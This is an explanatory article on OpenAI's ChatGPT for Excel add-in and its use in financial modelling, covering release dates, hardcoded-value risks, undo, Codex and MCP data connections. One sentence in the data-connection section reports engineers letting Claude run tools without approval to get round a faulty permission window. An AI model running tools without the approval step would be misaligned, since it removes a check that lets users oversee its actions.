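# ChatGPT for Excel: OpenAI's 2026 spreadsheet add-in and its use in finance

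## Spreadsheets in finance and the release of March 2026

ChatGPT for Excel is a version of the chatbot ChatGPT that runs in a panel beside the spreadsheet in Microsoft Excel. A user types a request in ordinary language, and ChatGPT builds a new spreadsheet, changes the open one or explains how it works. OpenAI released the product on 5 March 2026 as a beta, an early public version with known faults. On the same day, it released GPT-5.4, the language model that powered the product at launch.

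OpenAI aimed ChatGPT for Excel mainly at finance. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) addresses the product to analysts, strategists, researchers and accountants, and announces connections between ChatGPT and several suppliers of financial data. The company wrote that it had worked with people in the industry to improve GPT-5.4 on jobs that take an analyst hours or days, and that the score on its own investment banking test had roughly doubled since GPT-5. On ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations such as banks, the add-in was off by default, and an administrator had to turn it on for particular users.

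Building spreadsheets for a bank is a demanding job for a chatbot, and the main way it can go wrong is easy to miss. A very small spreadsheet can illustrate the problem.

### A financial model in six numbers

An Excel file, called a workbook, consists of one or more sheets, each a grid of cells. A cell holds either a value that someone typed, such as a number or a label, or a formula that calculates the cell's value from other cells. When someone changes a number, Excel recalculates every formula that depends on it.

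A financial model is a workbook that calculates a company's results or value from assumptions the user can change. For example, an analyst might assume that a company with revenue of 100 this year will increase it by 5% next year, and that costs will be 60% of revenue. The analyst enters 100, 5% and 60% in separate cells, and formulas use them to calculate next year's profit. Revenue is 100 × 1.05, or 105. Costs are 60% of that, or 63, which leaves a profit of 42.

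Now the analyst's manager thinks 5% growth is too hopeful and asks for 3%. The analyst changes one cell, and revenue becomes 103, costs 61.8 and profit 41.2.

That works only if the revenue cell holds a formula. Suppose whoever built the workbook calculated revenue in their head and typed 105. The cell then contains a hardcoded value, a number typed where a formula should be, so it stays at 105 when growth changes. Costs and profit, which depend on revenue, do not change either.

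| Next year | Growth 5% | Growth 3% | Growth 3%, revenue hardcoded at 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 105 | 103 | 105 |
| Costs | 63 | 61.8 | 63 |
| Profit | 42 | 41.2 | 42 |

At 5% growth, the faulty workbook and the sound one give identical results, so checking the output against the original assumptions doesn't reveal the error. Excel shows no error message because a typed number is a valid cell entry. Both sheets display 105, and a reviewer has to select the cell to see whether it contains a formula or a typed number. The reviewer also can't treat every typed number as an error, because the 100, the 5% and the 60% are supposed to be typed.

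An error of 0.8 in a profit of 41.2 is small, but people in finance change assumptions mainly to find out what happens when things go badly, and the error can then be much larger. If revenue falls by 10% to 90, profit falls to 36, while the workbook with the hardcoded 105 still shows 42. A lender using that workbook to check whether the company could pay 40 in interest would wrongly conclude that it could. Reviewers in finance care so much about a fault that leaves today's figures correct because the firm is relying on the workbook for cases nobody has run yet.

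Professional financial models are much larger. The standard form is the three-statement model, which links the income statement (revenue, costs and profit), the cash flow statement and the balance sheet so that a change in one carries through to the others. If the small company's customers and suppliers all settle in cash at once, and it pays no tax or dividends, its profit of 42 adds 42 to its cash. On the balance sheet, assets and the owners' stake both rise by 42, so the two sides stay equal. At 3% growth, each of these figures should become 41.2.

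Modellers use that equality as a check, but it catches only some hardcoded values. If someone has typed 42 into the cash line, then at 3% growth cash rises by 42 and the owners' stake by 41.2, so the balance sheet is out by 0.8. The check misses the typed 105 because the wrong profit flows consistently through all three statements, and the balance sheet still balances.

### What the language model does

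A language model is an AI program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text plausibly. (A financial model, by contrast, is a workbook.) An Excel formula is a short piece of text, so a language model can write one, but it can just as easily write a fixed number such as "105". Someone who looks only at the finished figures can't tell which of the two is in the cell. According to OpenAI, the add-in builds with the same formulas that teams already use and leaves the calculation to Excel. This is the right design for avoiding the problem, though testing is needed to establish how often it succeeds.

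An add-in is software from another company that runs inside Excel, usually in a side panel, and can read and change the open workbook. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and checking results as it goes. If a user asks an agent to cut growth to 3% and report the effect on profit, it has to find the growth cell, enter 3%, let Excel recalculate, read the profit cell and reply. If profit is still 42, a competent agent looks for the reason and finds the typed 105. A chatbot that only answers questions cannot do this because it never sees the recalculated workbook.

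OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as a single model that combined the programming ability of an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with better reasoning and tool use, and said it had focused particularly on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. The version in ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking, could outline a plan before it started, and the user could redirect it partway through. In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended the new Excel add-in to its Enterprise customers.

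Some of the more striking claims about GPT-5.4 apply to products other than the Excel add-in. The model could take in up to a million tokens at once (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), and it could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. OpenAI offered both abilities in Codex, its programming agent, and in the API, the service through which outside developers use its models. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking could handle the same amount of text as its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI gave no figure for the Excel add-in in its launch post, so the add-in may not have been able to take in a bank's largest workbooks at once. Computer control matters less here, since an add-in can read and change cells directly.

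### From beta to general release

OpenAI warned beta users to expect some slow responses, some tidying of formats and layouts, and some manual work on complex formulas. News reports and OpenAI's own post disagree about who could use the beta in its first weeks.

eWeek's *ChatGPT Comes to Excel as OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.4-Powered Spreadsheet Tools* (2026), published the day after the launch, reported that the rollout covered only the United States, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's post now lists worldwide access for its business and education plans, and access outside the European Union for individual subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans. The news reports are almost certainly right about the launch, because The Decoder and TechInformed named the same three countries, and three outlets are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. TechInformed's list of eligible plans also lacks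 the K-12 school plan that the post now includes. The best explanation is that OpenAI started in three countries, widened access during the beta and rewrote the passage without marking the change.

The date of that change is unknown. The rewritten passage still calls the Excel product a beta and promises a Google Sheets version later, which suggests a date before 22 April, when the Sheets version arrived. But OpenAI may have changed one sentence without updating the rest. Individual subscribers in the EU had access by the general release in May at the latest.

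Sources also disagree about the version for Google Sheets, Google's rival to Excel. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported for Fortune on launch day that the Excel and Google Sheets versions were both in beta. The headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.4 is apparently a big spreadsheet fan* also linked Google Sheets tools to the new model. But OpenAI wrote in its post that the Sheets version was "coming soon". Later editing of the post cannot explain this disagreement, because eWeek and TechInformed both reported the "coming soon" wording at the time. The date to use for the Sheets beta is the one OpenAI gave, 22 April, about seven weeks after Fortune reported it.

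The update of 22 April also added skills and data connections to the Excel add-in. Skills are saved sets of instructions for recurring kinds of task. Data connections, which OpenAI calls apps, let ChatGPT fetch information from an outside provider or a firm's own systems. For the add-in's first seven weeks, an analyst could use these connections in ChatGPT itself but not in the Excel panel. The March announcement had presented the add-in and the financial data connections side by side, and a reader could easily have taken them for one working system.

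OpenAI made the add-in generally available on 5 May, two months after the beta, for Excel and Google Sheets on every ChatGPT plan. It also moved both versions to a newer model, GPT-5.5. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, users on Free and the cheap Go plan had limited use, while Plus and Pro subscribers had a usage allowance shared with Codex. Plus and Pro subscribers could buy credits once they had used up the allowance. Organisations had a free preview until 2 June. From 6 July, according to the *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, Enterprise and university customers paid for the tokens each task consumed instead of a fixed number of credits per task. A large workbook or a long chain of edits therefore costs more than a quick question about one formula.

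OpenAI announced a PowerPoint version on 21 May, according to the technology site Thurrott. Quartz (2026) reported that the beta was open to every major subscription level from the start, a much less cautious launch than Excel's, which was limited to paying customers in three countries. PowerPoint reached general release on 6 July and Word followed on 17 September, again on all plans including Free. For Enterprise customers, OpenAI set Word access to be on by default from 1 October, whereas in March it had left the Excel add-in off until an administrator turned it on.

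### The add-in in late 2026

By the autumn the separate Excel product had become part of a single add-in for Excel, PowerPoint and Word, which the Microsoft Marketplace lists as OpenAI's *ChatGPT*. The add-in is at version 2.0.0.1 and was last updated on 15 September 2026, two days before OpenAI announced the Word version. Google Sheets users install a separate product from Google's own marketplace. OpenAI's help article, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, still uses the old product name and describes availability as global on all plans, though an employer's settings can still block access. The article also explains that Codex, in the ChatGPT desktop app, can work on an open Excel workbook through the add-in.

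It is less clear which language model the add-in uses now. The last one OpenAI named for it was GPT-5.5, in the update of 5 May. Neither the Marketplace listing nor the help article names a model. ChatGPT itself has since gained newer models. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats in October, and by the end of that month had two GPT-6.1 models in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks.

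The add-in probably moved to newer models as well. OpenAI's stated practice is to keep a model in ChatGPT for about 90 days after its successor appears. GPT-5.6 was in ChatGPT by 6 August, so GPT-5.5 would leave around the start of November. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Word* also suggests that the add-ins' models change. It says that the price of a task in Word depends on "the model you use", which implies that there is more than one. But the 90-day practice covers ChatGPT and may not extend to the add-in, and OpenAI does not upgrade all its products together. When GPT-6 came to ordinary chats, the models behind Work and Codex did not change.

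GPT-5.5 is the last model confirmed for the add-in, which probably now runs on a newer one. A trial from March 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 and one from mid-May on GPT-5.5, so the results of either are a poor guide to the add-in that a bank would install in December.

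## What the product documents say the add-in does

OpenAI recommends the add-in for much the same jobs as at launch, whichever language model it now uses. The company describes those jobs in its launch post, its help article and the Microsoft Marketplace listing, and teaches some of them through OpenAI Academy, its training programme. These sources are good evidence of what OpenAI designed the add-in to do and which faults it admits to, but weak evidence of how often the add-in succeeds, because OpenAI is selling it.

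### The tasks and how to ask for them

A user can ask the add-in to fill an empty workbook. OpenAI suggests requesting "a formatted monthly budget with categories, totals, and charts". The user can also attach files for the add-in to draw on. For example, an analyst could attach a company's annual report and ask for a sheet of its revenue and costs. In May, Dogra (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is Now Inside Excel and Google Sheets* that the limits were 20 attachments per message and 25 MB per file, and that accepted types included PDFs, images, Word documents and CSV files.

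Dogra's example builds a workbook in stages. The user asks for made-up sales data on five products over three months, then for one sheet of raw data and one summary sheet, and finally for formulas that total the sales by product and by month. The summary is worth checking closely before the last request, because the user has not yet asked for formulas. It is safer to ask for them at the start.

Most work in finance starts with an existing workbook. In OpenAI's sample request for changing assumptions, the user tells the add-in to edit only the inputs sheet, leave the formatting alone and summarize what it changed. These restrictions matter because a company's model may contain separate growth rates for revenue, wages and rent, and "cut growth to 3%" could mean any of them. OpenAI warns in the Marketplace listing that ChatGPT may edit or delete content by mistake if a request is unclear. The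 summary is useful, but it comes from the same language model that made the edits, so comparing the workbook with a saved copy is a more reliable check.

Scenarios are sets of assumptions that a user wants to compare. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a new sheet with a base case, a better case and a worse case. In the small company's model, growth of 5%, 8% and −10% gives profits of 42, 43.2 and 36. The add-in could write a column of formulas for each case, or it could run the model three times and type in the results. Both sheets look the same until someone raises costs from 60% to 65% of revenue. The formulas then show 36.75, 37.8 and 31.5, while the typed results do not change. OpenAI does not specify which method the add-in uses, so users should specify one in their request.

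OpenAI also recommends the add-in to people who inherit someone else's file. Its training handout, *ChatGPT for Excel*, comes with a staff planning workbook for an invented company. The first request asks ChatGPT to inspect every sheet, summarise what each contains, identify the sheets that hold the authoritative figures and list the plan's main drivers. It also tells ChatGPT not to edit anything yet. This order is sensible because the user can correct any misunderstanding before ChatGPT edits the workbook.

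To fix a broken formula, the user can ask the add-in why a cell shows an error and have it explain the chain of formulas behind that cell. If someone deletes a sheet that B90 refers to, B90 shows an error, and so does every cell that depends on it. A user who sees the error in B145 may therefore be many steps from the cause. Asking about an error helps only with faults that Excel has flagged, and a 105 typed into a revenue cell produces no error. Dogra's version goes further by asking ChatGPT to check the revenue formula and correct it if it is wrong, but the language model then has to determine what the right formula would be.

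Cleaning data is the task where a quick request can do the most harm. OpenAI's sample request is to standardise a sheet's formatting, fix inconsistent labels and remove duplicates. Changing "U.K." to "United Kingdom" throughout is harmless, but two identical rows in a list of payments may be one payment entered twice or two real payments of the same amount, and only someone who knows the business can tell. The handout's more careful request is to audit five sheets, rank the problems by their effect on the business and show the records that a person should review. A follow-up request adds a column for each problem's status and highlights the affected cells in red.

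The last job on the list is summarising across sheets. OpenAI suggests asking for trends and anything unusual across three sheets, and the handout ends with a new summary sheet for executives that covers the recommended plan, budget risks and decisions needed. Figures on such a sheet can be formulas that refer to the source sheets, so that they update when the sources change. Written sentences usually don't update, so if the add-in writes "profit is 42" as text in a cell, the cell still shows 42 after profit changes.

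### One request, step by step

The small company's model fits in six cells.

| Cell | Meaning | Content | Displayed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Revenue this year | `100` | 100 |
| B2 | Growth | `5%` | 5% |
| B3 | Costs as a share of revenue | `60%` | 60% |
| B4 | Revenue next year | `=B1*(1+B2)` | 105 |
| B5 | Costs next year | `=B4*B3` | 63 |
| B6 | Profit next year | `=B4-B5` | 42 |

The user opens the panel and types "Cut growth to 3% and show the effect on profit."

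OpenAI states that ChatGPT processes the request, any attachments and the "relevant spreadsheet context", but doesn't explain how the software selects what is relevant. With six cells, it can send everything. With a workbook of forty sheets, it has to select, and the user can narrow the selection by typing @ and the name of a sheet. The add-in almost certainly reads the formulas as well as the displayed values, because OpenAI claims that it can follow how formulas connect one sheet to another, and the displayed values alone don't show that. The language model can infer from the labels and formulas that B2 holds growth and B6 holds profit.

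OpenAI wrote in its launch post that ChatGPT asks permission before it changes a workbook, so that users can review each step. A good request here would name B2, its current value of 5% and the new value of 3%. OpenAI has not published the wording of these requests or explained whether one approval covers a single cell or a batch of edits.

It is also a little uncertain whether the permission step still works as it did in March. Windows Report's *ChatGPT Lands Inside Excel & Google Sheets as an Add-On* still describes it in its coverage of the general release. The later help article and the September listing leave it out, and the listing tells users to monitor changes closely. The step has probably survived, but users shouldn't expect it to show them the full extent of a large edit. OpenAI advises them to ask, before big changes, for a plan that lists the exact sheets and ranges the add-in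 will modify, which would hardly be necessary if every permission request already laid out the whole edit. OpenAI Academy's *Skill Lab*, a live class scheduled for 14 May, also covered asking for a plan first.

Once the user approves, the add-in enters 3% in B2. It doesn't need to edit any other cell, because Excel recalculates the model, and B6 now shows a profit of 41.2. OpenAI's documentation describes this division of work between the add-in and Excel.

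To report the effect on profit, the add-in should then read B6 again and compare the new value with the earlier 42, which is no longer in the sheet. OpenAI does not describe this second reading. A language model could also calculate 41.2 itself, and would probably get such an easy sum right, but the answer would then depend on the model's arithmetic instead of Excel's. Users can check the figure in the panel against the one in the cell.

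The reply might read "Profit falls by 0.8, from 42 to 41.2", with links to B2 and B6. OpenAI says that ChatGPT explains what it is doing as it works and links its answers to the exact cells it refers to and updates. These links are more useful in a workbook with thousands of formulas than in this six-cell example, because the reviewer would otherwise have to search for the number being discussed.

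A user who changes their mind can undo the edit. askdatadawn, in *ChatGPT for Excel is incredible, but somehow… free*, recommends Excel's own undo function, which has worked for outside add-ins only since 2025. Before that, an edit by such an add-in cleared Excel's entire undo history, according to Wu (2025) in *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins*, a post for developers by a Microsoft product manager. The user could not reverse that edit or anything they had done before it. Microsoft announced the change six months before OpenAI released the Excel beta.

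Excel now treats each batch of commands from an add-in as one undo step by default. A developer can combine several batches into one step, but the group closes after 20 seconds unless the developer extends it, up to a maximum of 120 seconds. One press of Ctrl+Z should therefore reverse the change to B2 and bring profit back to 42. Ten minutes of editing can't fit into one group, so reversing it probably takes many presses, though OpenAI hasn't documented how it groups the add-in's edits. Wu also wrote that "most" add-in actions can be undone, so some may not be. OpenAI advises duplicating the file before important work. A copy is better protection than undo because Excel discards its undo history when the workbook closes.

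### What makes the result checkable

A reviewer who doubts the 41.2 can select B6, see that it subtracts B5 from B4, and trace those two cells back to the inputs. The reviewer can also set growth to zero and check that profit becomes 40. Neither check requires using ChatGPT or trusting its explanation. If a chatbot gave only the figure 41.2, the reviewer would have to redo the calculation.

All this depends on the add-in having written formulas. The growth request carries little risk, because the right edit is to type a number into an input cell. The risk is greater when the add-in builds or repairs a calculation. If B4 is empty and the user asks for next year's revenue, the add-in might hardcode 105. It might also write `=B1*1.05`, which fixes the growth rate inside the formula, so changing B2 has no effect. This second error is harder to find, because a reviewer who searches only for typed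 numbers will miss it.

The links to cells don't remove the problem. If B4 contains a typed 105, profit stays at 42 when the user asks to cut growth, and the link leads to B6, where the formula is correct. The error is in B4, which feeds B6. Excel's Trace Precedents command is more useful here because it draws arrows to a formula from the cells that feed it. A typed 105 has no arrow leading to it, and the only arrow to `=B1*1.05` comes from B1. Either result shows that the calculation doesn't use the growth input.

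OpenAI does not promise that every calculated cell will contain a formula, but users can ask for this and for a separate cell for every assumption. They can then change one assumption and check whether the right results change.

Some answers don't rest on a calculation that Excel can check. Under the heading of scenario analysis, the handout includes a request for ChatGPT to identify which of the invented company's departments are most at risk of missing their goals and to recommend trade-offs. The request doesn't involve changing any assumption in the workbook. ChatGPT can support its answer with staffing gaps and budget figures from particular cells, which a reviewer can verify. But the ranking of departments is the language model's judgement, and a manager has to assess it as they would a colleague's.

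### Skills and web search

A user who always wants formulas and separate assumptions can put those rules in a skill. Across ChatGPT, OpenAI describes a skill as defining when to use a workflow, which steps to follow and what form the result should take. In the add-in, the user picks a skill from a menu or types @ and its name. A bank could write a skill for its quarterly forecast that sets the sheet order, the number format and the final checks.

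The add-in comes with default skills for financial modelling and for corporate finance formatting. OpenAI names them in its help article but doesn't list their rules. The formatting skill may well include the convention, common in banks, of showing typed inputs in blue and formulas in black. That convention helps a reviewer find hardcoded values, but it isn't conclusive because a typed number can also be formatted in black.

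OpenAI states in its September listing that skills from ChatGPT do not carry over to the add-in automatically. The July listing has no such line. OpenAI may have changed how skills work over the summer, or it may have been answering a common complaint about existing behaviour. A firm that has already written skills for ChatGPT should confirm that the approved skill is present in the add-in before staff rely on it. Data connections, however, can carry over from a user's ChatGPT account if the employer's settings allow it.

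The add-in can also search the web for information to put in a workbook. An analyst might ask it to find the current central bank interest rate and enter it as an assumption. The rate is an input, so a typed number is correct here, not a formula. But a cell containing 4% does not show where the figure came from or its date, so the analyst should also ask for the source and date in the cells beside it. The number will not update by itself when the central bank changes the rate. OpenAI tells users to review citations along with formulas and changed cells.

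### Working on an open workbook from Codex

Users can work in the add-in's panel or have Codex work through the add-in. Codex now does general work on a computer as well as programming. On 9 July OpenAI brought it into a new ChatGPT desktop app, where it is available on every plan, including Free. Codex can't control an open Google Sheets file in the same way.

The user signs in to the add-in, opens the workbook and switches to Codex in the desktop app, then either mentions @Microsoft Excel or asks for work on the open workbook. Codex can then inspect and change sheets, formulas, values, formatting and charts. It can optionally open Excel and start the add-in itself, if the user's system allows it to control the computer.

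Codex is most useful when a task involves more than the workbook, because it can run code and use files on the user's computer. Suppose the small company keeps its sales in twelve monthly files, each with slightly different column names. Codex could write a short program to combine them and then put the total in B1 as this year's revenue. In the panel, the user would have to attach the files and would have less control over how the add-in matched the columns.

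The drawback of this approach is that some of the calculation happens outside Excel. If the program adds up the sales, B1 receives a typed total with no formula, and a reviewer who opens the workbook can't see how Codex treated refunds or the odd column names. The user can prevent this by asking Codex to put the combined rows on their own sheet and total them there with a formula. Keeping the program with the workbook would also help.

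OpenAI also says that Codex may not control Excel directly for every spreadsheet request. It doesn't describe the alternative, but Codex most likely uses code to edit or create the file. Excel's undo function would not reverse such a change. OpenAI documents no permission step specific to this method and asks users only to review the changes before they save or share the workbook. The advice to copy an important file first therefore applies more strongly to Codex than to the panel.

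Since June, Enterprise customers have also been able to add plugins for investment banking and public equity investing to Codex. Each one bundles skills, data connections and starter requests for a particular profession. OpenAI has not made clear whether the plugins' skills also work in the Excel panel. The September warning about ChatGPT's skills suggests that a firm should test this before relying on it.

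### Limits at launch and limits that remain

OpenAI has changed its list of the add-in's limitations more than its list of tasks. In March, it listed limitations in the quality and speed of the work. In its latest documents, it warns mainly about missing features and unintended changes.

| Limit | Launch post, March 2026 | Help article and September listing |
|---|---|---|
| Some slow responses | Listed | Not listed |
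| Formatting that needs cleanup | Listed | Not listed |
| Complex formulas that need manual work | Listed | General advice to review formulas |
| Incomplete support for macros | Not listed | Listed |
| No access to ChatGPT memory | Not listed | Listed |
| Chats separate from ChatGPT history | Not listed | Listed |
| Unintended edits or deletions | Not listed | Listed |
| ChatGPT skills do not carry over automatically | The add-in had no skills yet | Listed |

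OpenAI stopped listing the March problems when it moved the add-in out of beta and on to GPT-5.5, but it has not announced that it fixed any of them. Speed and formatting may well have improved with the newer model. OpenAI replaced the remark about complex formulas with a broader warning that outputs may be incomplete or incorrect, so it is safer to assume that limit still applies. The limits missing from the launch post may already have existed when it was published. Android Authority's *Tired of creating and editing spreadsheets?* (2026) reported the lack of memory, the separate chat history and the incomplete support for macros one day after general release.

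Macros are small programs stored in a workbook, usually written in a language called VBA, that carry out a series of steps. Some large financial models need one to produce a correct result. In a loan model, for instance, the interest may depend on the size of the loan while the size of the loan depends on the interest, and a macro copies values back and forth until the two agree. If the add-in changes an assumption in such a model and can't run the macro, Excel recalculates the ordinary formulas but leaves the loan at its old size, so the sheet mixes old and new results. Users would need to run the macro themselves after every edit.

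In May, Dogra gave a longer list of unsupported features: VBA, Power Query (which imports and reshapes data), Office Scripts, slicers, advanced charts, pivot and Data Model features, and data validation (which restricts what a user can enter in a cell). The last item seems to conflict with OpenAI's handout from the same month, in which ChatGPT adds a drop-down column, because Excel normally creates drop-down lists through data validation. Dogra's list was probably too strict or already out of date. OpenAI's help article now lists only VBA and macros as examples of features that "may not be fully supported". It is safer to test any other advanced feature on a copy of the workbook.

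In May, the add-in could also return partial results for very large workbooks, according to Dogra, because the language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI advertises the add-in for "large, multi-tab files", which is consistent with Dogra's account if most large files fit within the limit and only the largest don't. Partial results are most dangerous when the user is looking for faults. If someone asks for every hardcoded value in a workbook and the add-in has read only half of it, they may wrongly conclude from a short list that the workbook contains few. Going through the workbook a few sheets at a time, and naming those sheets in the request, reduces the risk.

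The add-in's separation from the rest of ChatGPT is mostly an inconvenience. The add-in can't use ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts and preferences from earlier conversations, so an analyst who has told ChatGPT that the company's financial year ends in June has to repeat this in Excel or write it into a skill. Conversations don't carry over either, so the analyst has to paste or attach a forecast worked out in ChatGPT before the add-in can use it.

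## How financial data reaches ChatGPT and the workbook

Figures can reach a workbook from the web or through a connection to a financial data provider, as well as from what the user types, pastes or attaches. Banks already subscribe to several such providers, and their analysts must be able to show where each figure came from.

### What the providers sell

Some financial data is not on the open web. LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange, sells analysts' forecasts and prices for shares, bonds and currencies. OpenAI's *LSEG*, the directory page for the LSEG connection, includes a sample request for forecasts for Vodafone and BT over the next two years. Moody's sells credit ratings and research on whether borrowers are likely to repay. Third Bridge sells interviews with industry experts. PitchBook and Crunchbase cover private companies, which publish little about themselves.

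Other data is public but slow to collect. An analyst comparing twenty listed companies would have to find the same line in twenty differently arranged sets of accounts. Daloopa sells a database of figures from these accounts for more than 6,000 stock tickers, with each figure tied to its source document. S&P Global and FactSet also sell company accounts in a standard form.

Without these sources, a language model can't report yesterday's share price and may get last year's profit wrong. Web search helps with published accounts, but a database helps more. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave AI agents 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer, such as a company's revenue in a particular quarter. With web search alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 51.2% correctly, or 70.8% when it reasoned at length first. When it could also use Daloopa's database, it answered 80.2% correctly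 without the longer reasoning and 89.2% with it.

The test favours the database, because Kim and Huang work for Daloopa and took the correct answers from the same data that the connection searched. In practice, an analyst can't be sure in advance that a provider has the figure. But the questions also suited web search, since the answers came from company documents. A web search may find nothing if the analyst needs a licensed forecast or an expert interview.

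### One figure from the provider to the cell

The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. Linking five AI assistants to ten data providers without a standard would take fifty separate connections. MCP reduces this to fifteen pieces of work, because each provider builds one server and each assistant adds support for such servers once. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024 and gave it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation a year later, according to A-Team Insight's *Now the MCP Layer is Commoditised, Are Entitlements the Next Challenge?*.

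An analyst might want General Electric's adjusted earnings for 2023, which leave out gains and costs that are unlikely to recur. If a company earned 40 this year after spending 5 on closing a warehouse, its adjusted earnings are 45. Buyers often value a company at a multiple of its earnings. At ten times earnings, this company is worth 400 based on its reported earnings and 450 based on its adjusted earnings.

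Kensho, a subsidiary of S&P Global, built S&P Global's connection to ChatGPT. Kensho's *Source code for kfinance.domains.line_items.line_item_tools* includes an example almost identical to this request, so we can follow the figure closely.

The analyst first needs an entitlement, the right under the firm's contract to see particular data. An administrator can turn the S&P app on or off for the firm. If it is on, the analyst signs in to an S&P account. According to S&P Global's marketplace page, the app requires separate access from Capital IQ, S&P's main research service. An analyst who can see a figure in Capital IQ may therefore still be unable to fetch it in ChatGPT.

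Next, ChatGPT turns the question into an MCP request. S&P's server supplies a list of tools with instructions for each, and the language model chooses a tool and fills in the details. Here it would enter General Electric, earnings before tax excluding unusual items, annual figures, and fiscal year 2023. S&P receives this request but not the analyst's question, according to Kensho's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

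Serious errors can probably enter most easily when the model chooses the item. If it uses a name that isn't on the list, the tool rejects it and suggests up to eight similar ones. But the list also contains earnings before tax *including* unusual items. If the model picks that, the request is valid and S&P returns a real figure for the wrong measure. The analyst may also have meant General Electric's own published adjusted earnings, which may exclude different costs from S&P's figure.

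The tool can also return figures for a different period than the analyst intended. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Apple's in September, so "2023" covers different months for each. If the model doesn't specify the type of year, S&P's tool uses the fiscal year for one company but the calendar year for several companies requested together. Microsoft's 2023 revenue can therefore change when the analyst adds Apple to the request. In *Inside Kensho's LLM-ready API*, McClure describes how Kensho's engineers made the system warn users about this. Kim and Huang traced a 5.6-percentage-point gap between Claude's scores on American and foreign companies to mismatched fiscal periods.

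Even a company's name can be ambiguous. General Electric, for example, spun off its healthcare business in 2023 and its energy business in 2024, and the remaining company now trades as GE Aerospace. Kensho recommends identifying a company by Kensho's own company number or a stock ticker rather than by name.

S&P's server then matches the company, checks the account's permissions and returns the figure, with notes on the source and the fiscal period. The same request gives the same result each time, but Kensho says the accuracy of the final answer depends on the language model. The data may be out of date, since S&P updates some datasets daily and others only weekly or monthly.

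Sometimes a data request returns no figure. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) explains that an MCP server can start normally and still fail when an assistant uses it. McClure reports that S&P's tools timed out in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, at a hedge fund. The engineers got around a faulty permission window by letting Claude run the tools without approval, and Anthropic later fixed the fault. An error message is safer than a replacement figure the model takes from the web or from memory, so the analyst should check that the citation leads to the provider.

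For public companies, Kensho now links each figure to the original filing in Capital IQ Pro. The link can help users catch a figure from the wrong year or company. It is less useful for catching the wrong measure, because earnings with and without unusual items may both come from the same filing.

Finally, the add-in puts the figure in a cell. As with a rate found on the web, the analyst should ask for the source, period and definition beside it. The analyst should also check the units. Kim and Huang's scoring accepted "$1.5 billion" for 1,500 million, which is fair in a conversation, but in a sheet with figures in millions, a cell containing 1.5 is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

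Fetching the right data doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Bypassing Document Ingestion* (2026) tested a system with a purpose-built MCP server on financial questions and found 69.7% accuracy overall. Accuracy was 80.4% on multi-step calculation questions for which the system had found relevant data.

### The connections available at launch

OpenAI's March announcement included new connections, existing ones and one that wasn't ready, FactSet. OpenAI named FactSet first among the integrations it was adding, but later in the post listed it as "coming soon".

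| Provider | Main data | Position on 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Credit ratings and research | Released that day |
| Dow Jones Factiva | News archive | Released that day |
| MSCI | Market indexes and risk data | Released that day |
| Third Bridge | Expert interviews | Released that day |
| MT Newswires | Market news | Released that day |
| S&P Global | Company accounts and earnings calls | Announced on 9 February |
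| LSEG | Prices, forecasts and news | Expected from December 2025 |
| Daloopa | Figures from company filings | Named as an integration, without a separate date |
| FactSet | Accounts, forecasts, ownership and prices | Coming soon |

S&P Global (2026) had announced its ChatGPT app almost a month earlier. According to Markets Media's *LSEG Collaborates with OpenAI*, LSEG had expected its connection to go live in the week of 8 December. A lack of technology probably doesn't explain FactSet's absence, because FactSet had opened an MCP server with nine datasets in December, after a trial with 45 firms and more than 800 users.

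A provider's name is also a poor guide to how much of its data a user can reach. CDO Magazine reported that LSEG would open its data in phases, and only to users with licensed credentials. In March, LSEG's own MCP tools still concentrated on currencies and bonds, according to *Bypassing Document Ingestion*. An analyst who wanted company accounts had better options. OpenAI's directory now also lists share prices, news and earnings-call transcripts for LSEG.

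Before the add-in gained data connections on 22 April, an analyst had to copy the figures into Excel or attach a file, which added a chance of losing a citation or misplacing a number.

Firms can also build their own apps with MCP, for example to reach an internal database of past deals. Such an app may work in ChatGPT but not appear in the Excel panel. OpenAI says developers should mark any tool meant for the add-in as read-only and non-destructive, and that tools without those marks may not appear. The rule makes sense because an analyst who asks for a figure doesn't expect the request to change the database.

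### ChatGPT for Financial Services

OpenAI changed part of this arrangement on 10 September 2026 with a version of ChatGPT Work for financial institutions. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and includes some financial data, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026). *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that firms need a ChatGPT Enterprise account and OpenAI's approval to use it.

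OpenAI designed the product with the investment bank Morgan Stanley and the smaller advisory firm Evercore, which helped choose the features. It started with investment banking and equity research. OpenAI reported that the two firms' teams struggled most to get reliable data and produce good documents. This is useful evidence of what bankers wanted, but the announcement contains no results from either firm's use of the product. Morgan Stanley also has a reason to praise the product, because the bank expects to influence how it develops.

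The largest change is that OpenAI now keeps a copy of the data from Daloopa, PitchBook, LSEG News and Crunchbase on its own servers and indexes it so that ChatGPT can search it directly. With an MCP connection, ChatGPT sends a request to the provider's server each time. A bank doesn't need a separate contract with these four providers or have to set up a connection.

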